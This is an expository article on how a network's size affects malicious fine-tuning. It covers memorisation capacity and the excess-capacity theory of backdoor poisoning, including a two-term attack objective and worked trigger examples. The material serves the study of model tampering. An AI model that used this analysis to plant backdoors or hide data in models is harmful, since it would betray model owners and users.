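# How a neural network's size affects whether it can be maliciously fine-tuned to reproduce a chosen target

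## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Malicious fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network to make it do something its owner or users would not accept. A classifier, the simplest kind of network to think about, assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass from one layer to the next. Training starts with random weights and uses a *loss function* to measure how far the network's answers are from the right answers on a set of labelled examples. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the measurement and adjustment many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts with the weights of an already trained network.

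NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines fine-tuning in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as the adaptation of a pre-trained model to a specific task or domain. Most fine-tuning is benign, but an adversary who holds the weights can use it to make the network reproduce a *target*, which may be a chosen output, a chosen behaviour, or a piece of stored data such as a private image. This is called *adversarial repurposing* when it goes against the owner's or users' interest and the network keeps its original function. The questions are whether a larger network makes adversarial repurposing easier and, if so, whether that is because larger networks can memorise more.

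The adversary can give the weights any values but cannot change the architecture, meaning the number, kind and size of the layers. One reason for this restriction is that a changed architecture would raise suspicion, for example if someone loaded a classifier and found an image generator attached to the end. *Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023), which hides private training images inside classifiers, likewise assumes that the altered model must have the expected architecture. The other reason is that an adversary who could add new parts could make up for any missing capacity, so the size of the original network would hardly matter.

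It is realistic to assume that an attacker has access to a model's weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), on fully transparent language models, describes an attacker who takes a model's weights, poisons them and redistributes the result, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful uses. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even an attack that needs thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a more restricted attacker. The developer hardens a small part of a language model, and the attacker may update the remaining weights but not delete, bypass or replace the protected ones. The relevant size in that case is presumably the number of weights the attacker can change, which is smaller than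 the total number in the network.

### One objective with two terms

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $m$ examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer to the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. To plant a target as well, the adversary adds a second term. In the notation of Amit and colleagues, lightly simplified, the objective becomes

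$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}^{1}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}^{2}\big(f'_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the original task. The second rewards closeness to the target, whose $n$ items are the $y'_j$. Here $f'_\theta$ is the network run in whatever way produces those items, which may be the ordinary way with a special input or, in *Transpose Attack*, with the layers in reverse order. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When $\lambda$ is zero, the adversary is just training a classifier, and when it is very large, correct answers on the original task count for almost nothing.

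When fine-tuning begins, the first term is already low and the second is usually high, so the early steps mostly reduce the second, while the first slows that progress. Size may matter because both terms depend on the same weights. If only a few settings of the weights solve the original task, nearly any step towards the target makes the classifier worse, but if a great many do, some of them may reproduce the target too.

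The same formula also describes training a fresh network on both tasks at once. Amit and colleagues did this with most of their models, and started from a pretrained network only for CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Results from one procedure don't necessarily hold for the other, because a fresh network can divide its weights between the tasks from the beginning, while fine-tuning has to work with weights already trained for a task.

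### Fidelity and preservation

The objective has two terms, so there are two measures of success. *Fidelity* is how closely the altered network reproduces the target. *Preservation* is how much of its original accuracy and behaviour it keeps.

An invented example shows why both fidelity and accuracy on the original task need to be measured. A traffic-sign classifier reads 94% of signs correctly, and an adversary wants it to store a photograph. After one attempt, the network reproduces the photograph exactly, but its accuracy on signs falls to 47%. After another, the photograph is slightly blurred and the accuracy is 93%. The first attempt is better if judged by fidelity alone. But it halved the network's accuracy on signs, so the adversary has replaced the network rather than repurposed it, and anyone using it on a road would notice within minutes.

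For the question of size, the mistake is worse than a wrong ranking. Suppose a small network and a large one both store the photograph perfectly, but the small one loses half its accuracy and the large one loses none. A study that reported only fidelity would find that size has no effect, even though the whole effect was in preservation.

Published work has settled on pairs of numbers much like these. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CAMH*, use two ratios. One divides the altered network's accuracy on the original task by that of an untouched network; the other divides its accuracy on the adversary's task by that of a network trained for nothing else. The first ratio can exceed 100%, because the adversary's data sometimes improves the network at its original task. The two numbers can also come far apart. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine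 Learning Models*, added a second task, sorting small photographs into ten categories, with a negligible loss on the original one, but the altered network got only 58.6% of those photographs right. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) the cost of storing more also falls on fidelity: as stored scans take up a growing share of a medical network's parameters, its skill at outlining anatomy stays stable and the scans come back gradually worse. (That method overwrites weights outright, so it illustrates the measures and says little about fine-tuning.)

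Fidelity and preservation are both harder to measure than a single figure suggests. Amit and colleagues score fidelity by pixel error, by structural similarity, and by whether a separate accurate classifier still recognises the reproduced image, because an off-centre reproduction of a face can have high pixel error and still identify the person. For preservation, similar accuracy does not guarantee similar behaviour. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they never err on the same input.

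### Three neighbouring attacks

In *data poisoning*, the adversary adds chosen examples to the training data and someone else trains the model. NIST distinguishes this control over part of the data from "model poisoning", in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. Model poisoning is the closest official category to repurposing by fine-tuning, but data poisoning can have the same aim. Salem and colleagues repurposed their classifiers entirely through poisoned data. An adversary who can only poison data doesn't directly control $\lambda$ or the number of training steps, so a failure may reflect weak control over the training rather than a lack of capacity in the network.

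A *backdoor* is a planted response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. It is one kind of target, and an adversary can plant it through the data or the weights. Salem and colleagues treat it as a special case of repurposing, in which the adversary's task is only to give triggered inputs a chosen label.

*Adversarial reprogramming* changes only the input. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein placed a small image in the middle of a larger one and trained the surrounding frame until an ordinary photograph classifier performed a new task, such as counting squares, with the label "white shark" standing for three. The weights don't change, so the network keeps its original function, which *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) counts as an advantage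 over fine-tuning.

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six trained networks to read handwritten digits with 95 to 98% accuracy. When they tried the same architectures with random weights, five of the six stayed below 46%. Each architecture had the same number of parameters in both cases, so the difference must come from what the trained weights already computed. Reprogramming therefore appears to reuse existing computations, and its success is poor evidence that a network has unused memory.

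### Depth, width and parameter count

"Size" refers to three quantities. *Depth* is the number of layers with trainable weights between input and output. *Width* is the number of units in a layer. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, width is the number of channels, and each filter outputs one channel. *Parameter count* is the number of trainable weights in the whole network.

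They do not grow together. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters needs nine weights for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel, so a layer with $a$ channels in and $b$ channels out has $9ab$ weights, leaving aside the biases (one added constant per channel). Take eight such layers on a colour image, which has three channels, and then make every layer eight times as wide:

| Layer | Channels in → out | Weights | Channels in → out, 8× width | Weights |
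|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 8 | 216 | 3 → 64 | 1,728 |
| 2 | 8 → 16 | 1,152 | 64 → 128 | 73,728 |
| 3 | 16 → 32 | 4,608 | 128 → 256 | 294,912 |
| 4 | 32 → 32 | 9,216 | 256 → 256 | 589,824 |
| 5 | 32 → 64 | 18,432 | 256 → 512 | 1,179,648 |
| 6, 7 and 8 (each) | 64 → 64 | 36,864 | 512 → 512 | 2,359,296 |
| Total | | 144,216 | | 9,217,728 |

Making the network eight times wider gives it about 64 times as many weights, because nearly every layer then has eight times as many input channels and eight times as many output channels. The first layer grows only eightfold, since the image still has three channels. Adding layers increases the count much more slowly. Each extra layer of 64 channels adds 36,864 weights to the narrow eight-layer network, so it would take about 246 extra layers to reach the wide network's count. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) states that, for its own family of networks,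 the number of weights grows linearly with the number of layers and quadratically with the widening factor.

The wide network uses the convolutional layers of VGG-11, an existing image classifier. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes VGG-11 as eight convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG family, gives total parameter counts from 133 to 144 million. Even in the smallest of these networks, over nine tenths of the weights are in the three fully connected layers, so the total count is a poor guide to the width or depth of the convolutional layers.

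This makes experiments on size easy to misread. Doubling a network's width also roughly quadruples its parameter count, so if storage improves, that result alone doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Amit and colleagues set out three hypotheses: more layers might help a network compress the features that images share, more units per layer might let it store a greater variety of images, or depth and width might matter only through their effect on the total number of weights.

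### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that larger networks are easier to repurpose runs as follows.

1. To reproduce a target, a network has to memorise it.
2. Larger networks can memorise more.
3. Some of that room is still free after the network has learned its original task.
4. Fine-tuning can reach the free room.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism when the target is a stored photograph. It is less clear how much a network must memorise for a backdoor, since one rule covers every triggered input. A target that the network can mostly build from features it already has may need very little memory.

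Premise 2 concerns *memorisation capacity*, the largest number of examples with arbitrary labels that a network of a given architecture can fit exactly. Because arbitrary labels follow no pattern, the network has to store each one. Amit and colleagues offer the premise as an intuition ("the more weights a model has, the more data it can memorize"), and mathematicians have proved exact versions of it for some idealised networks.

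Premise 3 is about *excess capacity*, the room to fit arbitrary extra behaviour without changing the answers on ordinary data. A large total does not guarantee excess capacity, because people tend to build larger networks for harder tasks, and a harder task may use up the extra room. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) measures excess capacity by how many irrelevant sets of inputs a learner can memorise on top of a correct classifier, and confusingly calls this measure "memorization capacity".

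Premise 4 introduces *fine-tuning capacity*, the number of arbitrary changes that can be made to a trained network's outputs by changing only a stated part of the network. Even if some setting of the weights performs the original task and reproduces the target, training that starts from the current weights may never reach it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the capacity that fine-tuning can use grows with the network. A network with a hundred times the weights but the same usable capacity would be no easier to repurpose.

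## How much a network can memorise

Premise 1 is about how much memory a target takes, and premise 2 is about how much memory a network of a given size has. Premise 2 is easier to start with because it can be stated precisely enough to prove or refute.

### An exact definition

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, define the memorisation capacity of a network with one output as the largest number $N$ that meets this condition:

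$$\text{for all distinct } x_1,\dots,x_N \text{ and all } y_1,\dots,y_N\in[-1,1],\ \text{some } \theta \text{ gives } f_\theta(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every } i$$

For any choice of $N$ inputs and labels, even one made to be as hard to fit as possible, some setting of the weights must give every input its exact label. The condition doesn't require that training would find that setting.

The *VC dimension*, an older measure named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is more lenient. It is the largest $N$ for which the network can give *some* set of $N$ inputs every pattern of two labels. The two measures differ for a straight line dividing a plane. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate the labels in all eight patterns, and the VC dimension is three. If the three points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two, so the memorisation capacity is only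 two. Capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, so any upper bound on the VC dimension is also an upper bound on capacity.

*Universal approximation* theorems guarantee that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like over a whole region, which contains infinitely many points. Memorising a finite list of points is much less demanding. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, point out that approximating functions over a $d$-dimensional region takes a width of at least $d+1$, while a network of width 3 can memorise a finite list in any number of dimensions if it has enough layers. A finite set of points can be projected onto a line without any two landing on the same spot, but a solid region can't.

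Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the term *unintended memorisation* for the information that a trained model retains about its particular training examples, beyond the general patterns in the data. A model's capacity is the most information of this kind that it can hold.

### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that ordinary networks can memorise a great deal is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, so that a network could only answer correctly by storing the answers. They used the same training settings as for the true labels.

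The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. A small version of Inception, a convolutional classifier, with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and so did a fully connected network with three hidden layers and 1.74 million weights. A small AlexNet with 1.39 million weights reached 99.82%, and a network with a single hidden layer and 1.21 million weights reached 99.34%. On new images, all four were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, and the networks they tested fitted that too. They began to fit the noise sooner than the random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of thing do. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a full-sized Inception learned 95.2% of the random labels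 without retuning.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why networks with this much capacity do well on new images, and they did not vary size systematically. The four CIFAR-10 networks made fewer mistakes the more parameters they had, but their error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and the networks differed in type as well as size. All of them had at least 24 weights per image. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary networks have plenty of capacity, but not where it runs out. The training method also matters. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the AlexNet failed to converge on the random labels.

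### Two weights per point

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The hidden units are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The construction has four steps.

1. Choose a direction $a$, which takes $d$ weights, and replace each input $z_i$ with its position along that direction, $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$. Almost any direction gives $n$ different positions. Number the points from left to right.
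2. Choose $n$ thresholds that interleave with the points, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$.
3. Let hidden unit $j$ output $\max(x-b_j,\,0)$. This is zero for every point to the left of its threshold. Unit 1 is therefore active for all the points, unit 2 for all but the first, and unit $n$ only for the last.
4. Choose the $n$ output weights $w_j$ one at a time. Only unit 1 is active for the first point, so $w_1$ alone settles that point's label. Then $w_2$ corrects the second point without disturbing the first, and so on to the end.

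For example, suppose three points at positions 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and the three units have thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At the first point, unit 1 outputs 0.5, so $w_1=2$ gives the right label. At the second, unit 1 outputs 1.5 and contributes 3, while unit 2 outputs 0.5, so $w_2=-6$ brings the total to 0. At the third, the first two units contribute $5-9=-4$ and unit 3 outputs 0.5, so $w_3=10$ brings the total to 1. A fourth point with any label would need one more unit. In general, the $w_j$ solve a system of linear equations whose matrix is triangular with positive numbers on the diagonal, so a solution always exists.

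The figure of $2n+d$ weights applies when all the hidden units share one projection. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every unit has its own $d$ incoming weights, so Yun and colleagues give the count as $(d+2)n$. This second count applies to an adversary who cannot change the architecture. For 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, where $d$ is 3,072, the first formula gives 103,072 weights and the second gives 153.7 million.

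A second hidden layer makes an enormous difference. If the two hidden layers have $d_1$ and $d_2$ units (both multiples of four), Yun and colleagues show that the network can fit any $N$ labels on any $N$ distinct points as long as

$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{4}\;\ge\;N$$

Two layers of 448 units are enough to fit 50,000 points, with about 1.58 million weights in all, roughly a hundredth of what the single layer needed. Yun and colleagues also prove that when $N$ exceeds $2d_1d_2+d_2+2$, there is always some dataset that the network cannot fit. The capacity of such a network therefore lies between about a quarter of $d_1d_2$ and a little over twice $d_1d_2$, where $d_1d_2$ is the number of weights connecting the two hidden layers. Doubling both widths raises both bounds about fourfold. This proves premise 2 for networks of this depth. For deeper networks, Yun and colleagues show that capacity grows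 at least in proportion to the number of weights, and they conjecture that it grows no faster at any depth.

These results assume only that the inputs are distinct, so they cover even the hardest arrangements, such as points along a line with alternating labels. Real data may be much easier to memorise. If the points are in *general position*, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane, the same authors calculate that a single hidden layer of 106 units can memorise a ten-category dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the images is enough to guarantee general position. A network can therefore memorise far more in practice than its worst-case capacity, so a worst-case theorem can overstate how many parameters are needed.

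### What depth buys and what it costs

Later results appear to break the link between capacity and the number of weights. Sontag proved in 1997 that fitting arbitrary sets of $N$ points takes a number of parameters proportional to $N$, but his sets include points that lie arbitrarily close together. Park and colleagues rule those out by requiring that the largest distance between two inputs is at most some fixed multiple of the smallest. Digital images satisfy this easily because pixel values come in whole steps. Under this condition, about $N^{2/3}$ parameters are enough. They estimate that 0.7 million parameters could memorise the labels of a million ImageNet images.

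Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a very deep network only 12 units wide can memorise $N$ data points with about $\sqrt N$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is nearly optimal, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $P$ parameters is at most of order $P^2$.

The construction packs many labels into one weight. For example, if four neighbouring points have the labels 3, 1, 4 and 1, the single weight 3141 can store all four, provided the network can read off the digit it needs. The first layers project the points onto a line, as before. The next layers identify which of roughly $\sqrt N$ groups the input falls into and retrieve two long integers for that group. One integer encodes the positions of the roughly $\sqrt N$ points in the group, and the other encodes their labels. The remaining layers extract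 the digits in order, compare each stored position with the input's position, and output the matching label.

The network uses its layers to extract the digits stored in a weight. Each extra layer adds another extraction step, so a deep network can use the same weight for many different points. If the depth is at most $L$, the construction needs about $N/L$ parameters.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the construction so that one can choose the width $W$ and the depth $L$ more freely. For inputs that are not too close together they find, up to logarithmic factors, that

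$$W^2L^2\;\approx\;N$$

Such a network has roughly $W^2L$ parameters, so the formula gives a capacity equal to the parameter count multiplied by the depth. Doubling either the width or the depth quadruples the number of points the network can memorise, but doubling the depth adds far fewer parameters, so depth appears to be a much more parameter-efficient way to increase capacity. This advantage disappears if the inputs may be extremely close together, in which case $W^2L$ must again be at least proportional to $N$.

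But somebody has to pay for those long integers. In the construction of Vardi and colleagues a weight has about $\sqrt N$ binary digits. For a million points that means, very roughly, a thousand weights of a thousand bits each, whereas ordinary networks store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. No cleverer construction can avoid this, and a simple count shows why. A network with $P$ weights of $B$ bits has at most $2^{PB}$ different settings, so it can produce at most $2^{PB}$ different labellings. There are $2^N$ ways to give $N$ points one of two labels. Hence

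$$N\;\le\;P\times B$$

A thousand weights of a thousand bits each hold a million bits in total, one for each point. So the deep construction stores the same information in fewer, longer weights, without reducing total storage. When weights have fixed precision, as they do in all networks used in practice, capacity can't exceed a fixed multiple of the parameter count, however the layers are arranged.

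Depth can still matter, because a network may memorise much less than its maximum and a different shape may bring it closer. Park and colleagues trained five residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) that had about 50,000 parameters each but different shapes. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the deeper and narrower networks reached higher accuracy on the training images. This is only limited evidence that depth helps memorisation, because the labels were correct and some of the gain may have come from learning real patterns instead of storing answers. There was also a limit to how narrow the networks could be, since those with only 5 channels failed to memorise CIFAR-10, although the theory requires a width of only 3.

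### Bits per parameter

The counting argument allows up to 16 or 32 bits of memory per weight, but training uses much less. Morris and colleagues measured how much it uses in small language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence.

They trained the models from scratch on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries $64\times 11=704$ bits. As with random labels, any information a model has about such a sequence must have been stored during training. They measured this information by compression, because the higher the probability a model assigns to a sequence, the fewer bits it takes to encode the sequence using the model. If a sequence takes 704 bits without the model and 4 bits with it, the model holds 700 bits about that sequence. They added up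 these savings over the dataset and repeated the training on larger datasets. The total rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

The capacity was close to proportional to the parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The table gives this rate for models with 16-bit weights, by number of layers and width.

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
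|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The largest of these models has 85 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the rate stays between 2.9 and 3.9. Depth does not have the steady advantage that the packing constructions would suggest. At width 32 the rate falls as layers are added, and at width 256 it is lowest for a single layer and about the same for the other depths. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits per weight, the average rate rose only from 3.51 to 3.83. A network that packed many answers into one long weight would have gained far more from the extra digits, so trained networks do not seem to store things that way.

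The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because training may miss the best setting of the weights. Morris and colleagues also warn that it may not apply to other datasets, architectures or training set-ups, and later measurements support this warning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to random labels in another family of small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and finds 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. This figure is also a lower bound, because the training was short and the measure counts a sequence only once its code length drops below 704 bits, so partly learned sequences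 can add nothing. The measured value was zero in some of the runs with the most data.

The rate therefore varies more than fourfold with the set-up. But within one family of models trained in one way, capacity rises roughly in proportion to parameter count, which *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also finds. This is good support for premise 2.

With a rate in hand, one can estimate what a stored image costs. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value, which makes

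$$32\times 32\times 3\times 8 = 24{,}576\ \text{bits}$$

At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing one such image takes about 6,800 parameters. The narrow eight-layer network of the previous section, with 144,216 weights, could hold about 21 such images, and the version eight times as wide could hold about 1,350. At the lowest measured rate, 0.785 bits, one image takes about 31,000 parameters and the narrow network could hold four or five. These estimates assume that the network has nothing else to remember. They also treat the image's pixels as random, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so a compressed copy is smaller.

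The sums give only a rough sense of scale for a classifier. Morris and colleagues' models had to produce every token of a sequence, so there were 704 bits to store per sequence. A classifier with ten categories produces one answer per image, and a random answer carries only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. All 50,000 random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment come to about 166,000 bits, less than seven uncompressed images of the same size. The small Inception therefore stored only about 0.1 bits per parameter, but it got every label right, so the experiment doesn't show how much more it could have stored. Unlike a fully connected layer, a convolutional layer also applies the same few weights at every position in the image, and this may change how much each weight can store. An adversary can often accept a slightly blurred image, which takes fewer bits than an exact one.

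### Arbitrary and familiar targets

Premise 1 is true by construction for random labels. It is only partly true for most targets an adversary might want, because a trained network may already contain some information about the target.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model that correctly answers what $2^{100}$ is. The answer has 31 digits, but a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to have stored any of them. They accordingly count as memorised only what a model holds about an example beyond what general knowledge of the data would supply. The same idea applies to a network that an adversary is about to alter. The new memory a target needs is the length of the shortest description of it for someone who already has the trained network:

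$$\text{new memory needed} \;=\; H(\text{target}\mid\text{network})$$

For random noise, this is the full length of the target, since the network doesn't help. For a target close to what the network already represents, it may be a small fraction of that.

The way networks treat familiar and unfamiliar material gives some evidence for this. When Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could hold, it memorised the passages with the rarest words most. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could recite one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Ordinary English passages took less storing, presumably because the model could predict much of them anyway. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with labels on ImageNet. With the same settings, their network got 99.5% of the true labels right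 in training, against 95.2% of the random ones. Random labels also took longer to learn. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) explains the slower training for networks with one hidden layer and gives a measure of complexity that clearly separates true labels from random ones on two image collections.

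A network can need far less capacity to learn a backdoor than to memorise arbitrary labels. Suppose an adversary wants a network to give 10,000 images labels chosen at random from ten categories. Memorising those labels takes about 33,000 bits, or some 9,200 parameters at 3.6 bits each. If all 10,000 images instead carry a white square in the corner and the adversary wants them all to get the same label, the network has to learn only one rule, and it probably already has units that respond to edges and corners. Another 10,000 images with the square would require no extra capacity.

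The capacity needed to memorise photographs is harder to estimate than the capacity needed for random data. A network that classifies faces has learned a lot about faces, so it should need less capacity to store a new face than a picture of static. But it has also been trained to ignore details that don't affect the category, such as lighting and background, and these make up much of a photograph. The difference therefore has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the network's capacity for random data alone.

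If the target is a simple rule, even a small network should have ample memory for it, and a larger one gains nothing from its extra capacity. Parameter count should matter a great deal when the target is a large set of arbitrary data, because capacity is then a real constraint. For targets between these extremes, a larger network may need less new memory if the target is familiar, because it has often learned more from its original task. An experiment might then find that larger networks are easier to repurpose, but this could be because of what they have already learned rather than their capacity.

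## The room left over after the original task

The capacities in the previous section are for networks that have nothing else to learn. An adversary starts with a network already trained for a task, so premise 3 depends on how much capacity that task leaves unused. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines this excess capacity exactly and proves that an adversary can plant a backdoor if and only if the excess is above zero. Manoj's later doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, uses the same measure.

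### A measure of what is left

Manoj and Blum consider binary classification, in which every input has one of two labels. In spam filtering, for example, a fixed rule $h^*$ gives each email its true label. The learner chooses from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as those one network can become under different weights, and $\mathcal{H}$ includes $h^*$. The learner minimises training error by picking the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.

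The adversary picks a trigger that doesn't change the true label, such as an unusual character, since spam that contains one is still spam. Without this condition, rewriting spam as an ordinary email could count as a trigger, and a filter that correctly let the email through would count as backdoored. The adversary puts the trigger in some spam messages, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The attack succeeds if the trained filter lets through nearly all new spam that carries the trigger and still sorts other mail correctly.

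To define excess capacity, take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that do not overlap. The learner can memorise them on top of the true rule if, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i \text{ and every } i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of clean inputs. The excess capacity is the largest such $k$. The left-hand condition is perfect fidelity and the right-hand one is perfect preservation. Together they imply that clean inputs practically never fall in the memorised sets, because otherwise a wrong label there would cost some accuracy.

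The adversary can choose the $k$ labels freely, so an excess capacity of $k$ amounts to $k$ bits of storage. A backdoor needs one bit, while the uncompressed 32×32 colour image from the previous section would need 24,576 if the adversary read it out one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Excess capacity is never larger than the VC dimension. Given one point from each of the $k$ sets, the learner can produce every pattern of labels, so the VC dimension is at least $k$. It can be larger because it also counts classifiers that get the original task wrong. Manoj and Blum show that excess capacity can be as low as zero or as high as the VC dimension. It is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single classifier. If the clean data consist of one point at the origin, a linear classifier through the origin in $d$ dimensions can memorise $d$ further points, which is its whole VC dimension, because the original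 task doesn't restrict the classifier.

### Enough for a backdoor, and necessary for one

Suppose the learner can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs on top of the true rule. Then, as Manoj and Blum prove, the adversary succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ by adding a number of poisoned examples of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

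where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned ones can be a tiny fraction of the training data. With an excess capacity of $k$ over sets that permitted triggers can reach, the adversary can plant $k$ different backdoors at once. A larger $\mathcal{H}$ has a larger VC dimension, so this guarantee requires more poisoned examples for a larger network. That may limit someone who can only slip in data, but an adversary who does the training can make as many examples as needed.

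If no set of triggered inputs is memorisable, no attack can meet the success conditions. The proof has two cases. If clean inputs sometimes fall among the triggered ones, mislabelling the triggered inputs causes mistakes on clean data, and the adversary cannot reduce those mistakes arbitrarily close to zero. If clean inputs never fall among them, a classifier that mislabels the triggered inputs and is correct on all other inputs would show that the learner can give the triggered set either label. The excess capacity would then be at least one, which contradicts the assumption that no such set is memorisable.

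### A free direction

A linear classifier with three inputs shows where the leftover room comes from. The clean data lie in the plane $x_3=0$, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of $x_1$. The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, so the weights $(1,0,0)$ reproduce the true rule.

The trigger adds 1 to $x_3$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, so the true label stays the same. With the weights $(1,0,2)$, the sum on clean data is still $x_1$ because $x_3$ is zero, so every clean answer stays the same. On a triggered input the sum is $x_1+2$, which is at least 1, so the answer is always "positive". For instance, the clean point $(-0.9,\,0.2,\,0)$ scores −0.9, and the same point with the trigger scores 1.1. The weights $(1,0,-2)$ would label every triggered point negative instead. The adversary can therefore choose either label, and the excess capacity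 is at least one.

Manoj and Blum prove the general version. If the data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions and the trigger may shift inputs in any direction, the excess capacity of a linear classifier is at least

$$d-s$$

Each unused dimension leaves room for another backdoor. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, the adversary can find a trigger without knowing where the data lie, by choosing a shift in a random direction. Such a shift lies mostly in the dimensions the data don't use, so it will probably work as a trigger if $d$ is at least of the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean point.

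The inputs $x_1,x_2,x_3$ need not be raw measurements. The same authors prove a similar result for any fixed list of features when the clean data activate only some of them. One can think of the units in a wide hidden layer as such features, though training a real network also changes the features.

### When the data fill the space

Now let the clean data fill the cube in which $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each run from −1 to 1. The true rule is still the sign of $x_1$. With the weights $(1,0,2)$, the clean point $(-0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$ scores 0.5, but its score should be negative. Any nonzero weight $c$ on $x_3$ tilts the boundary and puts a wedge of clean data on the wrong side. If the points are spread evenly through the cube, the tradeoff is as follows.

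| Weight $c$ on $x_3$ | Clean inputs labelled wrongly | Triggered negative inputs labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 87.5% |

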